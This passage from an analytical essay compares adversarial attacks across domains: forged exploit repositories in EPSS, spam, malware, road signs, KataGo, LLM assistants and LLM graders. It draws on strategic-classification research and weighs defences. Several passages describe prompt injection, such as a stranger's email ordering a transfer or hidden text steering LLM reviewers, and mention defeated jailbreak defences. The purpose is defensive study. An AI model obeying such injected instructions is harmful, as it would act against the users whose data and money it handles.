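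| Vulnerability data | Whole advisories and exploit repositories | Minutes, with a free account or form | Enough plausibility to pass review | Publication or rejection | Up | Investigate or patch | Days, once someone tests the code | Outputs moved in simulation; invented flaws cost defenders time |
| Spam and phishing | The whole message or page | Minutes, sometimes plus thousands of test messages | The offer or lure, and the link | Slow | Down | Deliver, block or refer to an analyst | Hours or days, through user reports | Real attackers got an email past a filter |
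| Malware | The whole file | Minutes of computing | A program that runs and does its harm | Unlimited with a private copy, little otherwise | Down | Block or run | When the program acts, or at a later scan | Researchers changed a product's decision |
| Road signs | The sign's surface | Printing, plus work on a substitute model | A sign that people still read correctly | Little, without the same car | Either: hide a sign or create one | Warn, slow down or stop | Seconds | Researchers changed what production cars displayed |
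| Go | Legal moves | Years of computing to discover, little practice to repeat | The rules | Every reply and result | Towards false confidence | The next move | The end of the game | Programs lost games |
| Assistants that read strangers' text | Part of the text | Almost nothing per attempt | Often an innocent appearance | None from the victim, plenty from the attacker's own account | Towards one chosen action | Send, pay or delete | Possibly never | Researchers extracted data from a product |
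| Language models as graders | Nearly all the text | Minutes of editing, plus the risk of a misconduct finding | An argument that also convinces people | Marks from the attacker's own account | Up for papers, either way for flaws | Accept, reject or set a deadline | Months or years for a paper | Scores moved in tests; hidden text put harmless phrases in real reviews |

A difference in one column can reverse a conclusion. A spammer and someone who plans to exploit a flaw both gain by lowering a score. The spammer can do this by adding words, but the evidence that an outsider can add to EPSS usually raises the score.

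Laboratory research has differed most from practice in its assumptions about what an attacker must preserve. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sort attackers by this constraint. Some must keep particular content recognisable, some must include a working payload, some must only avoid suspicion, and some face no constraint. More than fifty papers on defences had instead assumed that the attacker receives a random input and may change it only by a small numerical amount. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need an undetectable change, and found no compelling example.

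A pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match might want to get past software that recognises the broadcast. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers want to see the fight and will put up with obvious changes. A defence that works only against invisible changes would not stop this pirate.

### Fragile boundaries and forged signals

Researchers use the word "adversarial" for attacks that succeed for two different reasons. Some attacks exploit a fragile decision boundary, so the model makes a mistake on an input whose meaning has not changed, such as a stop sign with a few stickers. Others use a forged signal to give the model false evidence, and the model may respond to that evidence exactly as it should.

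One way to tell whether the model's rule or its evidence is at fault is to imagine giving an expert the same information the model receives. The fault lies in the rule if the expert would get the answer right, and in the evidence if the expert would get it wrong too. A driver looking at the stickered sign still sees a stop sign, and a moderately skilled Go player looking at KataGo's board can see that the ring of stones is in danger. But version 3 of EPSS received only a yes or no for exploit code on GitHub and three counts of posts. An expert with only those entries could not tell that the repository was empty.

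A model can be right on average and still be wrong about every forgery. Suppose attackers exploit 10% of flaws that have a genuine public exploit and 1% of all other flaws, and half of the exploit repositories on GitHub are empty. If the model sees only that a repository exists, its best estimate is

$$0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 1\% = 5.5\%$$

Attackers would exploit about 55 of 1,000 flaws with repositories, as the model predicts, but the estimate is too low for the 500 with real exploits and too high for the 500 with empty repositories. A better learning algorithm could not separate the two groups, because their inputs are identical. When the error comes from a fragile boundary instead, the input already contains the information needed for the right answer, so a better model could in principle use it.

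The EPSS experiment and the invented SQLite flaws belong with the forged signals, and the ring attack on KataGo belongs with the fragile boundaries. The other cases contain both:

- **Road signs.** Stickers exploit a fragile boundary, while a convincing copy of a speed-limit sign is a forgery that would mislead a human driver as well.
- **Malware.** The text from a video game exploited a fragile boundary in Cylance's model, because an analyst could see that the program never used it. A signing certificate obtained by impersonating a business is a forged signal.
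- **Spam.** Innocent words don't stop a reader from recognising a sales pitch. A message from a hijacked account carries a good reputation that belongs to somebody else.
- **Assistants.** A human secretary would know that a stranger's email has no authority to order a transfer, so most prompt injection exploits a fragile boundary between data and instructions. If the email falsely reports that the manager has approved the payment, the secretary might also believe it.
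- **Graders.** A hidden order to praise a paper would not sway a person who noticed it, but an invented experiment might.

### An empty repository and an altered picture

In both Ikar's experiment and an attack on an image classifier, the attacker changes the model's input while the thing the input describes stays the same. The two differ in other important ways.

The most instructive image attacks spread a tiny change over thousands of pixels, so that many small effects add up. Ikar could affect at most four of 1,477 features, and he switched one of them from "no" to "yes", the largest change that feature allows. Researchers may call either change small, but the first is small in how much each pixel changes and the second in how many features change. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about the stickers on a stop sign, which are a small change only if one counts the altered pixels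 and ignores how much each one changed.

An image attacker also needs to calculate a direction in which to change the image, since random noise of the same strength has little effect. Ikar didn't need to do this, because the developers of EPSS had published the kinds of evidence they used, and anyone could guess that an apparent exploit would tend to raise the score. Research on gradients, and on small effects that accumulate across pixels, is therefore almost irrelevant to his result.

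Ikar's repository was public, and anybody who opened the file would have seen that it was empty, so it could work only if nobody looked. His description of adversarial attacks as "often imperceptible" therefore doesn't fit this case. The simulated 2015 campaign against a Twitter-based detector, fake GitHub stars and the attic full of unread books are much closer comparisons. They raise useful questions, such as how many accounts a forger needs and whether anyone checks what those accounts produce.

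The comparison with images may become more useful as EPSS changes. If version 5's classifier for exploit code examines the code itself, a forger would have to write code that the classifier labels as an exploit but an expert would recognize as doing nothing. The classifier's decision boundary would be fragile, and the research on malware detectors and altered images would then be relevant.

### Strategic classification

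Research on strategic classification applies to forged signals better than image research does, because it studies people who deliberately change signals that are easy to alter. In the game described by Hardt and colleagues, the Jury can account for the Contestant's response in advance.

The school that selects pupils by the number of books at home might want families with more than 100. If a place is worth $200 to parents and a book costs $4, they will buy up to 49 books, for $196, but not 50. If the school requires 101 books, any family that already owns at least 52 will buy enough to qualify. If it requires 150, only the families it wants, those that already own at least 101, will do so.

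The rule now sorts the families correctly, but a family with 101 books must buy 49 useless ones to get a place it already deserved. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, point out that classifiers designed to resist gaming can be too strict and so burden society.

A higher bar would do more harm in EPSS. Deserving parents can at least pay to clear it, but usually nobody is trying to raise a dangerous flaw's score. If a security team raised its patching threshold to allow for forged repositories, it would leave some flaws unpatched even though the evidence for them was genuine.

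The Jury also has to know the cost of each change. Hardt and colleagues used 15 features in their test on review spam. They considered four easy to increase and gave them a cost of 0.1 per unit: the number of words, the number of different words, the number of capital letters and the number of reviews the user had posted. The other features had a cost of 1, mostly because changing them would reduce the spammer's income. They call the exact values "rather arbitrary".

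*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) later repeated their experimental setting. An ordinary model was 81% accurate when nobody responded to it and about 54% accurate when people did, where guessing would score 50%. A model trained to account for the response, using the correct cost function, was about 80% accurate when people responded. A defender facing real attackers has to estimate that cost function and may get it wrong.

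### Causes and correlates

Hardt and colleagues judge the Jury by the Contestant's original input, so changing the input can't make the Contestant better qualified in their game. In real life, a change sometimes does improve a person's qualifications. For example, a child may read books that were bought to influence a prediction about the child. Miller and colleagues call a response "gaming" if it changes the prediction but not the outcome the model predicts, and "improvement" if it changes both for the better.

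One example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more to get the job will also become more skilled. But if skilled engineers just tend to contribute more, the extra contributions will raise applicants' scores without improving their skill. The company's past data could look the same in both cases.

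For a classifier f, Miller and colleagues define the improvement that it encourages as

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y_{\text{after}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Y_{\text{before}}\big]$$

Y is the outcome that matters, such as engineering skill, and E is the average over everyone. "After" means after people have changed their features in response to the classifier f. If I(f) is above zero, the classifier encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming.

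In EPSS, Y is whether attackers try to exploit the flaw. Publishing working exploit code can make an attempt more likely, because attackers can copy it. An empty repository gives them nothing to copy, but in version 3 either one could change the same feature from "no" to "yes". Posts about a flaw are probably more a correlate of attacks than a cause, since people often discuss a flaw because attacks have begun, though a post may also draw an attacker's attention.

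Choosing features that cause the outcome is not enough to prevent forgery. A working exploit is a cause of attacks, but the model's input was whether a repository appeared to contain one, which is easier to fake. Jacobs and colleagues say they looked for a correlation between published exploit code and exploitation. A correlation is enough for forecasting as long as nobody produces the signal to change the forecast.

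Miller and colleagues also show that a classifier can encourage improvement even if none of its features cause the outcome it predicts. This happens when raising the signal by improving takes less effort than faking it. For example, a test score doesn't make anyone a better engineer, but if cheating is hard enough, the easiest way to raise the score is to study.

An employer would welcome that result, but it would be awkward for EPSS. If EPSS counted only working exploits, the easiest way to raise a flaw's score might be to publish one. The higher score would then be correct, because the flaw would be more dangerous. Few people would publish a working exploit just to waste a security team's time, but any remaining attempts to raise scores this way would still be harmful.

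Finding out which features are causes is difficult. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a classifier to encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering how the variables cause one another. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) explains that researchers have either made assumptions about the causes or learned from how people respond to successive classifiers. The question is still open, and *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) addresses it.

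### The same gain at two prices

Whether a forgery is worthwhile can depend on costs, even when its effect on the score stays the same. In a hypothetical case, a security team patches every flaw with an EPSS score of 8.8% or more, and an attacker values wasting one day of the team's time at $300. The attacker picks a flaw scored at 7% and can add 0.34 to its log-odds, which is what Ikar would have added if his signals caused the whole rise. This raises the score to about 9.6%, and the team patches the flaw.

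The 0.34 increase is worth $300 to the attacker. If an empty repository is enough to produce it, the attacker might spend $20 worth of time and come out $280 ahead. If EPSS counted only working code, and writing that code cost $5,000, the attacker would lose $4,700 on the same increase. For a flaw that starts at 0.1%, an increase of 0.34 would not change the team's decision, so it would be worth nothing to the attacker.

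The example assumes that the signals would have the same effect on a different flaw, but with decision trees, they might not. Still, it shows why a percentage change in a score means little without a threshold and a price. Apruzzese and colleagues found that only 3 of the 88 research papers they reviewed gave a cost in dollars, and those figures covered expenses but not human effort.

### Conditions for the analogy

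A successful attack on one system is good evidence that a similar attack would pay on another only if several conditions hold. Each one has held in some of the eight cases and failed in others:

| Condition | A case that meets it | A case that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| The errors have the same cause | Unused text in malware and innocent words in spam both outweigh bad evidence | Stickers exploit a fragile boundary, while an empty repository is a forged signal |
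| The attacker can make the change in the real world | Malware authors can add text that the program never uses | A forger cannot take a flaw off the US government's list of exploited flaws |
| The attacker can learn enough about the target | Skylight Cyber could take apart its own copy of Cylance | Patches designed on public models failed in 28 of 30 tests on production cars |
| The easy direction is the profitable one | Added words lower a spam score | Added evidence usually raises an EPSS score, which alerts defenders |
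| The change crosses a threshold | An email with hidden French words reached its recipient | Ikar's target stayed far below any practical threshold |
| No simpler method works as well | An outsider can email an assistant but cannot search the victim's files | Someone can knock over a stop sign |
| The target stays the same for long enough | KataGo was frozen while the attacker trained | A spam filter may retrain before the spammer recovers the cost |

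An analogy with images can fail on more than one condition at once, as it does for network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic. An image attacker can change each pixel separately, but *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* points out that the features of network traffic are highly correlated and constrained. For example, an attacker who sends more packets also changes the number of bytes and probably the length of the connection. Outsiders also have little access to the detector.

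The condition about simpler methods is easy to forget because laboratory tests usually allow only one kind of attack. Gilmer and colleagues compare subtly altering a stop sign with knocking it over, which works in any light and at any distance. Wind also blows signs over, so a self-driving car must cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a classifier would be worth having if it resisted tiny alterations but recognised ordinary signs less well.

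Only the strong form of the claim requires all of these conditions. If only the first two hold, the earlier attack is still a reason to expect that someone could change the new system's output.

### A general weakness or a particular deployment

Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that after a decade of work, nobody has solved even the simplified problem of attacks that make small changes to pictures. They expect language models to be harder to defend because there is no natural limit on the text an attacker may write and no exact definition of a harmful answer. They see "little hope" for this broader problem if researchers can't make progress on a narrow, well-defined one.

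*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks had defeated more than 50 published defences. Attackers and researchers have also found ways to make linear spam filters, neural networks, Go programs and language models fail, so the vulnerability is not specific to one design.

Other researchers hold that whether any of this matters depends on the details of each deployment. They include Gilmer and colleagues, among them Ian Goodfellow, who helped develop the fast gradient sign method. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) finds it unclear how the usual threat model for altered pictures applies to deployed vision systems or to models in other fields. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that any attack will succeed given enough resources, so a defence should aim to increase the resources an attack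 needs. They consider a defence useful even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

The large number of broken defences is weaker evidence about deployed products than it may seem. Many of these defences were designed to protect image classifiers, and researchers often attacked them with full access to the model and the ability to edit a digital file. An attacker who lacks those advantages, or who would gain nothing from a successful attack, may never try to attack a deployed product.

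A threat model contains only the attacks its author thought of. Nobody is known to have exploited KataGo's weakness against rings of stones before a program discovered it. Designers of malware detectors assumed that a trusted digital signature was hard to get, but criminals got one by impersonating companies. A threat model can also become outdated as attacks get easier. Rewriting a paper eight times to please a reviewer would once have taken an author weeks, but a language model can now do it.

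Rando and colleagues accept that newer language models are generally harder to attack, but they distinguish the average attack from the worst one. Testers can measure a low average success rate, such as OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra, and still miss an attack that nearly always works. Rando and colleagues also warn that layers of secret safeguards protect users but make it harder for outsiders to check how strong the protection is.

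*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* predicted early in 2025 that outside researchers would break fewer language-model defences because the tests would cost too much. Later that year, Nasr and colleagues broke most of the twelve defences they tested. They needed a prize contest and a long automated search to do it, so the concern about cost was reasonable, but high costs have not stopped such tests.

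The broader view is a sensible starting point for a model that nobody has tested. Its owner should expect that someone with enough access could change its output. But the owner can't tell from this view whether anyone would gain by doing so, which can differ between two security teams that use the same model with different thresholds.

### Which defences carry over

Adversarial training suits fragile boundaries, provided that defenders can generate the attacks they expect. That is fairly easy for small changes to pixels, but Rando and colleagues note that for prompt injection, developers train mainly on attacks they already know. Adversarial training has a different effect when the attacker forges a signal. If the model's input records only that a repository exists, examples of empty repositories cannot teach the model to recognise them, so it can only learn to give every repository less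 weight.

Retraining on new data has the same limitation. In the earlier example, the model estimated a 5.5% chance of exploitation when half of the repositories were empty. If the empty share rose to 90%, a retrained model would estimate 1.9%, even for flaws with a genuine exploit, whose actual chance is 10%. Forgers would then gain little, but the model would have lost most of a useful signal. Hardt and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their goal.

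Retraining works better against fragile boundaries, but the defender must learn the correct labels quickly. Users can report spam within hours, whereas a conference may not learn for years that a paper was wrong. It also matters whether the attacker adapts to each new model. Gilmer and colleagues explain that an attacker whose method doesn't depend on the defender's model will keep producing the same kind of input, so the defender can collect examples and learn to recognise them. An attacker who studies each new model and adapts to it leaves no stable pattern. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier reviews for overlooking that modern models change. If a detector changes often enough, the attacker may have to start again before benefiting from the last attack.

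The natural way to counter forged signals is to check where they came from. Running the supposed exploit, or checking whether an account has a good record, supplies information the model lacked. These checks don't prevent KataGo's mistakes, because its record of the board was already accurate, and they don't help a model read a genuine stop sign with stickers on it. They help partly with prompt injection, since an assistant can give less authority to text from a stranger, but the stranger may have hijacked a colleague's account.

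**Monotonic models** are useful in other systems when a feature has a fixed meaning and attackers can add to it more easily than they can remove it. Much of the evidence in EPSS fits that description. A rule that more evidence of exploitation can never lower a score would stop an attacker from lowering a flaw's score by adding posts or repositories. Jacobs and colleagues list no such restriction among the settings for version 3. The rule would not stop anyone from raising a score, as Ikar tried to do. It would not make sense for pictures or Go, where a brighter pixel or an extra stone may favor either answer.

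Limiting the harm a model's errors can cause is the most widely applicable defense, because the defender doesn't need to know why the model erred. An assistant that cannot send confidential data to a new address is safer whether the attacker exploited a fragile decision boundary or told the model a convincing lie. Similarly, a conference can refuse to let a model's score decide whether a paper is accepted.

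But such limits mostly restrain actions, and some attackers want the defender to do nothing. If malware gets a low score, the antivirus product lets it run, and if a dangerous flaw gets a low score, the team leaves it unpatched. Requiring approval before the system acts would not help in either case. The defender needs protection that works without an alarm, such as keeping vulnerable machines off the internet and backups out of ransomware's reach.
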